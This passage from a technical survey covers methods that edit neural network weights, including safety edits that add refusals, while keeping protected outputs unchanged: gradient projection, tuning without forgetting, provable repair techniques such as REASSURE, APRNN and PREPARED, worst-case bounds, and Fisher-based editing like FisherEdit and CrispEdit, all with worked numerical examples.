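| Recomputed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Recomputed every 2 steps | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 | 80.59 |

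On SimpleQA, computing the gradients only once protected the model no better than using no projection, while recomputing them frequently prevented the drop in score. But MMLU scores fell slightly as the gradients were recomputed more often, and IFEval scores were lowest when they were recomputed most often.

### First-order and exact preservation

A network with two weights shows why the direction has to keep changing. Its first layer multiplies the input by a and its second multiplies the result by b, so an input of 1 gives the output f = ab. Suppose a = b = 1 and we want to change the weights while keeping f at 1.

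At this point, f rises equally fast with a and with b, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves f unchanged to first order. But a straight step to (1.1, 0.9) lowers f to 0.99, and in general a step of size t gives f = (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t².

The weights with ab = 1 form a curve, and the path (eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ) follows it. Since eᵗe⁻ᵗ = 1, f stays at exactly 1 for every t. At t = 0.1, the weights are about (1.105, 0.905), which is close to the end of the straight step but on the curve. The direction along the curve is (a, −b), so it changes as the weights move.

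Training takes separate steps, so it can only approximate such a curve. The table shows f after a total movement of t = 1, divided into equal steps.

| Steps | f, direction computed once | f, direction recomputed at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 |

With a fixed direction, the weights end at (2, 0) however many steps are taken. With a recomputed direction, each step of size h multiplies f by 1 − h². These small changes add up, but making the steps ten times smaller cuts the total change in f to roughly a tenth, even with ten times as many steps. The bound for SAVeR² contains the squares of the learning rates for the same reason. Curvature penalties address the same second-order error.

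The same reasoning works for any smooth network. Let θ be a list of N weights, F(θ) a list of m protected outputs, and J the m × N matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. If J has rank m at the current weights θ₀, then by the implicit function theorem, the weights near θ₀ that satisfy F(θ) = F(θ₀) form a smooth surface of dimension N − m. Near θ₀, we can vary N − m of the weights freely and compute the other m from them. In the example, N = 2 and m = 1, and the formula for the remaining weight is b = 1/a.

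If safety training calls for movement in direction s, we can follow

dθ/dt = (I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J)s

with J recomputed at every moment. Multiplying the right-hand side by J gives zero, so the protected outputs never change.

The rank condition fails at a = b = 0, where both derivatives of f are zero. The weights with ab = 0 form two lines that cross at this point, so there is no single tangent direction there. The condition also fails if the list contains redundant outputs. For example, if the list includes every token's probability, one is redundant because the probabilities always add up to one, so the developer has to leave at least one off.

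A practical method can take a straight step and then correct the remaining error with Newton's method:

θ ← θ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(F(θ) − F(θ₀))

One correction moves (1.1, 0.9) to about (1.1045, 0.9054), where f = 1.00002. This shrinks the error from 0.01 to about 0.00002, and further corrections can reduce it to the limit set by rounding.

### Tuning without forgetting

Control theorists have developed this idea for neural ordinary differential equations, the limit of residual networks as the number of layers goes to infinity. Bayram, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Control Theoretic Approach to Fine-Tuning and Transfer Learning*, call their method tuning without forgetting. In the disturbance decoupling problem, a safety edit was a disturbance. Here the weights are the control:

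dx/dt = g(x(t), u(t))

Depth t runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and u(t) contains the weights at depth t. A fixed readout R maps the final state x(1) to the output.

Suppose the network already gives the right outputs for several inputs, and a developer wants to add another pair, such as a harmful request and a refusal. To first order, a weight change δu shifts the output for an old input by

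∫₀¹ R Φ(1, t) B(t) δu(t) dt

where B(t) describes how the weights at depth t affect the state there, and Φ(1, t) carries the resulting deviation to the output. The integral is the continuous counterpart of C A_{L−1} ⋯ A_k E, added up over all layers. The algorithm finds the weight changes that make the integral zero for every old input, projects the new example's gradient onto them and takes a step. It then repeats the calculation at the new weights.

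Researchers in continual learning, which trains a network on one task after another, had already used related projections. Gradient episodic memory corrects an update only if it would increase the loss on stored examples. Orthogonal Gradient Descent makes each update orthogonal to stored gradients, and Adam-NSCL restricts updates to an approximate null space of earlier tasks' layer inputs.

The 2024 guarantee was first-order. In *Geometric Foundations of Tuning without Forgetting in Neural ODEs*, Bayram, Belabbas and Başar (2025) acknowledge that its errors may accumulate and prove that exact preservation is possible. The controls that keep a finite list of pairs fixed form a smooth submanifold of finite codimension, an infinite-dimensional version of the surface above. Each pair removes as many dimensions as it has output numbers. The theorem has three conditions:

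- The network must be able to produce all the listed outputs with a single choice of weights.
- For each listed input, small weight changes must be able to move the final state in any direction to first order.
- Wherever the constraints from different pairs meet, they must be independent.

The last two conditions together serve the same purpose as full rank. Bayram and colleagues argue that they usually hold, because many neural networks have far more weights than they need and constraints are typically independent. A developer would still need to check them for a particular list.

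Bayram and colleagues conclude that their original algorithm preserves old outputs exactly, but the theorem does not establish this for steps of finite size. The equation dx/dt = tanh(b(t)), a special case of the networks they discuss, gives a counterexample. If x starts at 0 and b is 1 at every depth, the output is 0.762. Raising b by 0.5 in the first half of the network and lowering it by 0.5 in the second half satisfies their first-order condition, but the output falls to 0.684. Preserving the output exactly requires continuously following the curved surface of parameters that preserve old outputs, or correcting the error after each step.

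The 2024 algorithm includes a refinement stage, which repeatedly moves the outputs closer to their targets, one example at a time. Bayram and colleagues tested it on a small network that learned whether points in a plane lie inside a circle. The network had already learned some of the points, and they added others to bring the total to 32 or 64. The error on the old points stayed nearly constant, but it rose with a method that only penalized distance from the original weights.

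A follow-up, *Control Disturbance Rejection in Neural ODEs* by Bayram, Belabbas and Başar (2025), combines the projection with training against small disturbances to the weights. This could help a protected behavior survive rounding or later changes. But the paper's approximate training objective is zero for any control that matches all the listed pairs exactly, so it does not distinguish fragile solutions from robust ones.

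### Room for edits and its cost

An exact output constraint leaves much more room for edits than an input-side guarantee. In the f = ab example, protecting the input 1 with NSPO's projection would forbid any change to either weight, because the input to each layer has only one dimension. Constraining only the output leaves the weights free to move in one direction, along the curve ab = 1.

The difference is just as large in a language model. With AlphaEdit's projection, protecting 5,000 tokens can use up 35% of the input dimensions of a second feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B. Keeping the model's final state the same at all those tokens requires at most 5,000 × 4,096 constraints on the weights, or about 20 million, which is about 0.3% of the model's 8 billion weight dimensions.

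Those constraints require a lot of memory and computation. The gradient of a single protected number has 8 billion entries and takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients for one logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts would take 16 terabytes, and the developer would have to recompute them as the weights changed. NSPO computes its projectors once, and its peak memory for Llama was 72.1 gigabytes, compared with 70.5 for GRPO with the penalty.

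### Inputs that are not on the list

NSPO's exact guarantee covers any input, even an unlisted one, whose activations lie in the protected span at every edited layer and token, while Tuning without forgetting covers only the listed pairs. Suppose a network computes y = b tanh(ax) with a = b = 1, and the developer protects its output at x = 1. The developer can raise a to 2 and lower b to 0.790 without changing that output, but the output at x = 2 falls from 0.964 to 0.789. NSPO would have forbidden this edit, and so protected the output at both inputs.

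In practice, NSPO's protection seemed to extend beyond the data used to build its projector. When the projector was built only from code, Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K after safety training, compared with 81.7% before. When it was built only from math, Qwen scored 24.5 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 24.1 before.

OGPSA's protection depended more on the choice of reference data. Qwen scored 1.57 on SimpleQA without the projection, 1.94 when the projection used only the helpfulness gradient, and 3.17 when it used only the truthfulness gradient. The benefit also varied with the kind of training. On AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to misleading changes in wording, supervised safety training lowered Qwen's score from 77.6 to 69.5 without the projection and 69.7 with it. After a second stage of training on preferences between answers, the score was 66.9 without the projection and 72.4 with it.

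## Repairing small networks with proofs: decoupled networks and local patches

Tuning without forgetting has to follow a curved surface because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Researchers in program verification, the field that proves properties of software, found two ways to avoid this problem. One splits a trained network so that its output becomes exactly linear in the weights of any one layer. The other keeps every weight and adds a small network whose output is zero almost everywhere. The researchers call such edits repairs because they usually correct wrong outputs, but the proofs apply to safety edits too.

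### Separating the two jobs of a weight

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the slope of the output within each linear region (a set of inputs that turn on the same neurons) and where the region ends. Changing a weight can therefore move an input into another region, where the output follows a different formula. This makes exact repair NP-hard even when the developer edits only one layer, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

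*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) splits a network into two channels, each with its own copy of the weights. The activation channel runs the original network and records which neurons are on. The value channel produces the output, but each of its neurons is on exactly when the corresponding neuron in the activation channel is on, regardless of its own input. When both channels have the same weights, this decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes only the value channel. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, each value neuron uses the function's tangent line at the corresponding activation neuron's input.

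For a given input x, all the slopes in the value channel are now fixed. If one value layer changes by Δ, the new output is

N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ

where J_x holds the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. In an ordinary network this equation is only a first-order approximation. In a decoupled network it is exact for a change of any size, as long as only one value layer changes.

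Protecting an input p adds the constraint J_p Δ = 0. Gradient projection uses the same equation, but here the output changes linearly with Δ, so the protected output doesn't drift. A linear program, which minimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, finds the smallest Δ that satisfies both the repair and the protection. If it finds none, then provably no change to this value layer can satisfy both.

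### A repair with a protected input

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method on a network with one input. For x between 0 and 2 it computes

y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

so y is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. They want the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let a and b be the changes to the weights into the two neurons, and c the change to the second neuron's constant. The repaired outputs are

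y′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

y′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The smallest repair, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

But this repair also moves the output at x = 2 from −1 to about 0.07. To protect that input, we add the constraint −2a + 2b + c = 0. A repair still exists, for example a = 0.6, b = −1 and c = 3.2, but the total change rises from 1.73 to 4.8. Protecting x = 0.75 is impossible because the constraint −0.75a = 0 forces a = 0, which also prevents any change to the output at x = 0.5.

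A decoupled network can be discontinuous. The activation channel still switches the second neuron on at x = 1, but after the first repair the neuron's value there is no longer zero, so the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47.

### From points to regions

So far the guarantee covers only listed inputs, but for piecewise-linear networks Sotoudeh and Thakur extend it to polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. Editing the value channel does not move the region boundaries, so the repaired output is still linear within each region. If a linear function stays within linear limits at the corners of a polytope, it stays within them throughout the polytope.

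In the example, suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Checking x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough, with x = 1 checked once for each of the two regions that meet there. The single change a = −0.2 satisfies all these constraints.

We can protect a region in the same way. If the old and new outputs agree at its corners, they agree everywhere inside it, which gives an exact guarantee for infinitely many inputs. Finding the corners is the hard part. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite results suggesting that a network with m neurons divides an n-dimensional set of inputs into on the order of mⁿ regions. With 1,000 neurons, that means about 1,000 regions along a line, a million in a plane and 10¹⁵ in five dimensions. Their tools could handle only lines and planes.

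### What decoupled repair cost

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on three networks. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones. The table gives both results where they tried two fine-tuning settings.

| Network | Weights | Repaired inputs | Loss, provable repair | Loss, fine-tuning | Time for provable repair |
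| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet (photos) | 727,626 | 752 photos | 5.3 | 15.4, 13.4 | 8 min 28 s |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from clean to foggy digits | 2.4 | 31.4, 3.2 | 10 min 56 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 planes | 0 | 11.9 | 21 s |

The SqueezeNet loss is probably slightly understated, because it comes from the best of ten layers, chosen using the same 500 or so images that measured the loss. For the full set of 752 photos, the method found a repair in seven layers, proved that no repair existed in two, and ran out of time on one. The losses arise because the linear program minimizes the change in weights without explicitly limiting the change in output at unlisted inputs.

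On the digits, the better fine-tuning setting lost only slightly more accuracy than provable repair, and it raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 60.0 points, compared with 42.9 for provable repair. But the proof covers every degree of fog along each of the 100 lines, whereas fine-tuning used only a sample.

In the aircraft test, the repaired network made no new errors on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The safety property applies to a five-dimensional set of situations, but the proof covers only ten planes within that set. The repaired network still violated the property on 290 of another 5,466 inputs where the original network had violated it.

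### A patch built from ReLUs

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticize repairs that change weights, because changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original network f unchanged and adds the output of a patch network h to its output. The patch acts on one linear region A and fades to zero just outside it, and the sum of the two outputs is continuous.

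The patch needs a correction and a switch. The correction is an affine function, p(x) = cx + d. Solving a linear program gives c and d that minimize the largest value of |p| on A while ensuring that f + p meets the specification throughout A.

For the switch, describe A by I inequalities of the form aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ, and define

s(z) = max(0, γz + 1) − max(0, γz)

This function is 1 when z ≥ 0, 0 when z ≤ −1/γ, and a straight line in between. The switch is

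g(x) = max(0, Σ s(bᵢ − aᵢ · x) − I + 1)

It equals 1 on A and drops to 0 wherever x violates any inequality by at least 1/γ. The full patch is

h = max(0, p + K(g − 1)) − max(0, −p + K(g − 1))

where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input domain. If g = 1, then h = p. If g = 0, both terms are zero.

Consider a network with inputs from 0 to 3, whose output should stay between 0 and 2:

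f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

Its linear regions are [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. Only the last one violates the limit, since f(3) = 3. The constant correction p = −1 is large enough, and nothing smaller works at x = 3. With K = 1, the patch simplifies to −g. Since A needs only the inequality x ≥ 2 within this domain, γ = 10 gives

f̂(x) = f(x) − max(0, 10x − 19) + max(0, 10x − 20)

| x | Original output | Patch | Repaired output |
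| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.95 | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The output on [0, 1] doesn't change. On the neighboring region [1, 2], it changes only for x between 1.9 and 2 and remains within the limits. A patch that fades too slowly can do harm. With γ = 0.5, it reaches back to x = 0 and lowers the output at x = 1 to −0.5. A steep patch also has a drawback, because the output now drops with a slope of −9 just before x = 2, so small changes to an input there have large effects.

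### The locality theorem

Fu and Li's theorem concerns a ReLU network on a bounded input domain. For a given specification and patched region A, it asserts that there is a number Γ such that, for every γ ≥ Γ:

- f̂(x) = f(x) on every linear region that has no point in common with A.
- Every linear region that touches A and met the specification before the repair still meets it afterward.

In the example, Γ = 1.

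The first claim is an input-side guarantee for every input in those regions. There are finitely many regions, and each one that does not touch A lies some distance away from it, so a steep enough patch is zero on all of them. Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound for γ to future work. A developer with a finite list of protected inputs doesn't need this bound. For each input, they can calculate the largest amount v by which it violates one of A's inequalities, then set γ to at least 1/v for the smallest v. This fails only if a protected input lies in A.

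Under the second claim, correct outputs stay correct, though their values may change. The proof treats the patch as a single number, but the claim can fail for a network with several outputs. Suppose a network must satisfy 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2y₂. Its output is (0, 0) up to x = 2, then changes linearly to (−2, −1) at x = 3. The correction p = (2, 1) repairs the last region, and no correction with a smaller largest entry does. As the patch fades, the formula subtracts the same amount from both entries until they reach zero. With K = 2, the patch equals (1, 0) where g = 0.5. The neighboring region, which was correct before the repair, now contains an input with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, which violates y₁ ≤ 2y₂. This happens however large γ is.

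Tao and Thakur also dispute the method's guarantees. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, they describe REASSURE as unsound (a repaired network can still break the specification) and incomplete (the method can miss a repair that exists). They cite a comparison by Tao, Nawas and colleagues in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). The counterexample above does not affect the first claim, because h is zero wherever g is zero, regardless of the number of outputs.

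### How local the patches were

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They repaired 100 misclassified test images, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Decoupled repair instead lowered it to 96.1%, and fine-tuning to 81.9%.

The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain of one percentage point. The patches apparently changed nothing else, including other mistakes of the same kind. That is a serious limitation for a safety edit, which should also work on requests the developer did not list. Retraining on the original data and the repaired images also reached 99.0%, although it changed the outputs more on average.

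The second test used a simplified aircraft network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while decoupled repair lowered it to 85.6%. Fu and Li also checked 79 regions that had met a mirror-image version of the specification, and all of them still met it after REASSURE's repair. Each patch added 66 weights on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700, nearly twice the original number. A decoupled network doubles the number of weights once, however many repairs it contains.

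Their largest network was a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million weights. A patch that started from the pixels would have been far too large, so they attached it to the 17th hidden layer, where it added about 500,000 weights. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% after decoupled repair. But the locality guarantee applied to activations at that layer instead of pixels. Two images that look nothing alike can have similar activations there, so the patch for one may change the output for the other.

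### Why a patch can edit what a projector cannot

While it protects the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), AlphaEdit cannot edit their sum, (1, 1, 0). A single extra neuron removes this obstacle:

n(k) = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 1)

It outputs 0 on both protected keys and 1 on (1, 1, 0), so multiplying its output by r changes only the third key's value, by exactly r.

This neuron also responds to (2, 0, 0) and many other keys. The switch in REASSURE uses more inequalities to enclose the region on every side. The protected inputs then only have to lie outside that region, so the dimension of the space doesn't limit how many there can be.

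Like any edit with an input-side guarantee, a patch also leaves the later layers nothing to transform on protected inputs.

### Why regions scale badly

Each ReLU adds an inequality to the description of a region, so the description grows with the network. If Llama-3-8B used ReLUs, each token would pass through 14,336 of them in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. The region around a 100-token prompt would have about 46 million inequalities in a space of 409,600 dimensions. A patch that used all of them would need about 2 × 10¹³ weights, more than 2,000 times as many as the model. Many inequalities are usually redundant. Fu and Li removed about 97% of them in the aircraft network by solving linear programs, but that would be a huge task at this scale.

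The benefit would be small because prompts are discrete, so the region around one prompt's token vectors may contain no other prompt. In that case, a table that maps the prompt to a prepared refusal would provide the same protection with much less work.

Real transformers do not have linear regions, because softmax, normalization, and the smooth activation functions that most language models use instead of ReLUs curve the output everywhere. This is less of a problem for decoupled repair of listed points, which needs only derivatives. In principle, a value channel could use tangents to softmax and normalization at the original activations. Protecting one logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts would require storing about 117 gigabytes of derivatives for a single feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B, or 16 terabytes for all the model's weights. The model would also have to run both channels,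 which would roughly double the computation, and the guarantee would cover only the listed prompts.

It is also hard to describe a behavior as a region. In Fu and Li's aircraft test, "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" becomes ranges for two distances and an angle. Nobody has comparable inequalities for requests for help with a crime. Paraphrases of the same request can also have different numbers of tokens, which puts them in spaces of different dimensions.

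A developer could try to define the region in a later layer, where harmful and harmless prompts may be easier to separate. CAST's gate is roughly such a region with a single condition, but it also opened for many harmless prompts.

### Successors and the largest models

Tao, Nawas and colleagues removed the need for a second channel in 2023. Their method, APRNN, edits an ordinary network by solving a linear program with inequalities that keep every neuron on or off as before at the listed inputs. The edit can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Because the inequalities rule out some valid repairs, the linear program can fail even when a repair exists.

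In their example, a small network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. APRNN changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output constant from −0.5 to −0.2, which brings the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1. The new constant also shifts the outputs for all other inputs. At x = 4, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.8. As with decoupled networks, a developer has to list whatever should stay the same.

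APRNN scales to the image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet152, and Tao and colleagues report that it was more efficient and generalized better than both of the 2021 methods. It describes a region by its corners, which works for shapes with few corners. But if each pixel of a 784-pixel image can vary within a range, the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses patches instead.

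PREPARED, which Tao and Thakur introduced in 2024, calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output over the whole input set, without needing corners or linear regions. It writes these bounds as linear constraints on the new weights. For example, if an input between 1 and 3 is multiplied by an adjustable weight w, the upper bound v must satisfy v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w, which covers both signs of w. PREPARED then searches for the smallest edit whose output bounds meet the specification.

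PREPARED also handles tanh and sigmoid. It solved all 423 single-property problems that Tao and Thakur took from a 2022 verification competition. Two baselines that combined older editing methods with a verifier solved 185 and 117. Tao and Thakur also applied it to a BERT transformer that classifies the sentiment of text, editing only the last layers. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses interval bounds in a similar way to repair unfair decisions over a whole set of inputs around a given one.

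Interval bounds can guarantee that a protected output stays within stated limits across a region, but they generally cannot prove that it stays exactly the same. Suppose two neurons both output x and the readout subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If x ranges from 0 to 1, separate bounds on the two neurons show only that the result lies between −1 and 1.

The largest language models edited in this line of work have between one and two billion weights. Tao and Thakur edited Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), using a method called ProGrad. ProGrad extends APRNN's idea from outputs to gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

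The goal was to make each model rely on the same words as a larger model when judging a sentence's sentiment. ProGrad satisfied every constraint with both 100 and 200 listed sentences, taking 9 to 10 minutes on Llama and 28 to 32 minutes on Qwen. With 200 sentences, accuracy on a separate set fell from 60.6% to 59.6% for Llama and rose from 85.9% to 88.1% for Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning met only 67% of the constraints on Llama and 38% on Qwen, and left both models close to chance accuracy.

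These proofs cover gradients only at the listed sentences, not in the regions around them. A developer could perhaps prepare a model for steering the same way, by requiring a protected output to have zero slope along the steering vector at listed activations. That would give a first-order guarantee, but the developer would still have to keep the preparatory edit itself from changing the output.

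## Bounds and tests for when the change cannot be zero

The provable repairs above work for small networks or short lists of inputs. A developer who edits a large language model and wants to preserve its responses to everything ordinary users ask will usually have to accept some change in those responses and try to limit it.

### Almost disturbance decoupling

Control engineers had the same problem with systems that fail the disturbance decoupling condition. Willems (1981), in *Almost Invariant Subspaces*, asked when feedback can make a disturbance's effect as small as the engineer likes. In the almost disturbance decoupling problem, every tolerance ε > 0 must have a feedback rule u = Fx that ensures

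‖output‖ ≤ ε ‖disturbance‖

where the norms measure the size of a signal over all time. Willems proved that such rules exist if and only if

Im E ⊆ V* + S*

V* is the subspace from the exact theorem, and S* is where the following recursion stops:

S_0 = {0}

S_{i+1} = Im B + A(ker C ∩ S_i)

S* contains the deviations that infinitely short, infinitely strong bursts of control can remove. Real feedback can only approximate such bursts, so if exact decoupling is impossible, the entries of F grow without limit as ε shrinks.

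Suppose dx/dt = u + d and the readout is x. V* contains only zero, so exact decoupling fails, but S* is the whole line. Under the rule u = −gx, a constant disturbance d makes x settle at d/g. Reducing x to 1% of d takes a gain of g = 100, and no finite gain reduces it to zero.

High gain does not work across layers. The same rule in a network gives x_{k+1} = (1 − g)x_k + d_k, so g = 100 multiplies any existing deviation by −99 at every layer. The best choice is g = 1, which still leaves the latest push d_k at full size.

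In a linear network with finitely many layers, if corrections can bring the readout change after a given push within every tolerance of zero, then some correction makes it exactly zero. This is because the readout changes that corrections can produce form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, and any such set that comes arbitrarily close to zero contains zero.

A fixed tolerance is more useful. In the three-entry example with a tiny stray weight, the old correction kept the leakage tiny, and knowing the edit in advance removed it entirely. Willems's second paper, *Feedforward Control, PID Control Laws, and Almost Invariant Subspaces* (1981), shows that these two results are linked in general. State feedback can decouple a disturbance approximately if and only if a controller that knows the whole disturbance in advance can decouple it completely.

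### Worst-case bounds

Willems' ε limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance. For a nonlinear layer f, the corresponding number is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest c for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. If an edit adds δ before layer k, and the later layers have constants c_k, …, c_{L−1}, the protected output changes by at most

‖C‖ c_k c_{k+1} ⋯ c_{L−1} ‖δ‖

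where ‖C‖ is the most that the readout can stretch a vector.

This bound holds for every prompt, but it quickly becomes too loose to use. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a factor of about 3,325. Suppose the top token leads by two logits, so it stays on top if every logit changes by less than 1. With ‖C‖ = 1, the bound guarantees this only for edits shorter than about 0.0003.

The true effect can be far smaller than the bound, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a deviation. Suppose odd layers multiply the first entry by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, while even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers then multiplies both entries by 0.75, so twenty layers shrink every deviation to about 6% of its original size, even though the bound still allows growth by a factor of about 3,325.

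Normalization makes this worse. Dividing each activation by its length moves (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) from about 0.0014 apart to about 1.4 apart. This expansion factor grows without limit as activations approach zero. Real models add a small number to the divisor, which caps the factor but at a large value, so a useful bound has to exclude very short activations.

Before editing a model's weights, a developer can calculate how far they may safely move. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) surround the current weights with a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic then bounds the model's outputs for every setting of the weights inside the box, using at most four times the computation of an ordinary run. An optimizer enlarges the box as long as the worst case still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy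 on an earlier task. Later training can use any data and any algorithm, provided that any weight that leaves its limits is moved back inside them.

The box is computed from a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 independent test examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 examples. These examples must be separate from any used to choose the box.

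Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. If each of 4,096 weights can move by 0.001 and every input is 1, the weighted sum can change by up to 4.1, although independent changes with random signs would typically add up to about 0.06. The bound for the next layer must then assume the worst case for all of its inputs at once. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks this can effectively freeze the early layers. Their digit classifier had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For a larger image classifier, ResNet18, they trained only the final linear layer on later tasks.

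An outside auditor might want to check the size of an edit without seeing the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) introduces cryptographic proofs that the change from a base model to its fine-tuned version stays within a limit on norm, rank or sparsity. To limit the change in behavior as well, the auditor also needs a bound like the ones above.

### Estimating the average change

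A developer can instead estimate the typical effect of an edit. Yang and colleagues do this in FisherEdit, which they proposed after finding that AlphaEdit's projector contributed little. They measure the change in the model's output probabilities with the KL divergence, the average of log(p_old/p_new) over outputs drawn from the old model.

Let u be the list of all weight changes. The divergence is zero at u = 0 and never negative, so it has no first-order term. For small u, it is therefore approximately

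½ uᵀFu

The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weights. The average is over a set of reference inputs and the model's own outputs for them.

Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and the edit changes the difference z between their logits. If p is the probability of "yes", then F = p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, raising z by 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.005, which is almost exactly right.

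The estimate can be badly wrong for large edits, which can overturn a confident answer even when small edits barely affect it. At z = 6, the model answers "yes" with probability 99.75%, and F is only 0.0025. For an edit that lowers z to 0, the estimate is 0.044, but the true divergence is 0.68, about 15 times as large.

The full Fisher matrix for one feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B would have about 3 × 10¹⁵ entries. Yang and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which replaces uᵀFu with a sum of F_ij Δ_ij² over the weights. This omits every interaction between weights. If an output depends on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal estimate is still above zero. If both rise by the same amount, the estimate is half of uᵀFu. If the output depends on the sum of 1,000 weights and they all rise by the same amount,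 the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Yang and colleagues take another shortcut by computing the gradients for the correct answers to 1,000 MMLU questions instead of for answers drawn from the model. In the yes–no example at z = 6, if the correct answer is "no", this makes the estimated sensitivity about 400 times too high.

FisherEdit replaces AlphaEdit's projector and uniform size penalty with this weighted one:

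‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

The first two terms store the new facts and protect earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit. The penalty applies to each batch of edits separately, so it can miss accumulated change. The total penalty for ten identical updates is ten times the penalty for one, but their combined effect on the output is about a hundred times as large.

The table compares AlphaEdit with FisherEdit after about 1,000 CounterFact edits. In each cell, AlphaEdit's score comes first.

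| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 / 99.9 | 90.2 / 90.9 | 73.3 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 / 99.9 | 64.2 / 71.1 | 66.4 / 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 99.5 / 99.4 | 75.8 / 79.5 | 72.8 / 73.3 |

These scores come from single runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama comparison with three random orders of edits, average specificity was 73.9 for FisherEdit and 73.8 for AlphaEdit, and the paraphrase scores were 92.7 and 90.2. On this benchmark, then, FisherEdit protects neighboring facts about as well as AlphaEdit does, and its edits carry over better to new wording, which is its main advantage. It did better at protection on another benchmark, Ripple, where Olmo's specificity was 42.3 with FisherEdit and 33.4 with AlphaEdit. FisherEdit also took only 18 minutes to prepare, while AlphaEdit took almost 11 hours.

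### Editing along flat directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same approximation, but to forbid some directions entirely. It aims to reduce the error on the new facts while keeping a measure of lost ability below a small tolerance. For a language model with the usual training loss, this measure equals the KL divergence above, so its curvature matrix is again F. CrispEdit finds the directions with high curvature on a sample of ordinary text and removes them from every training step.

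To make this practical, CrispEdit ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assigns a curvature to each pair of an input direction and an output direction. It multiplies how strongly ordinary text uses the input direction by how sensitive the model's predictions are to the output direction. If these numbers are 4 and 0.01, the curvature is only 0.04, so CrispEdit may allow the change, while AlphaEdit forbids it because it uses only the first number.

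Ikram and colleagues prove that every layer edit within AlphaEdit's exact null space also has zero curvature. Some zero-curvature edits fall outside that null space, so CrispEdit allows more edits than AlphaEdit. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because zero curvature preserves the protected outputs only to first order, like the straight step in the f = ab example.

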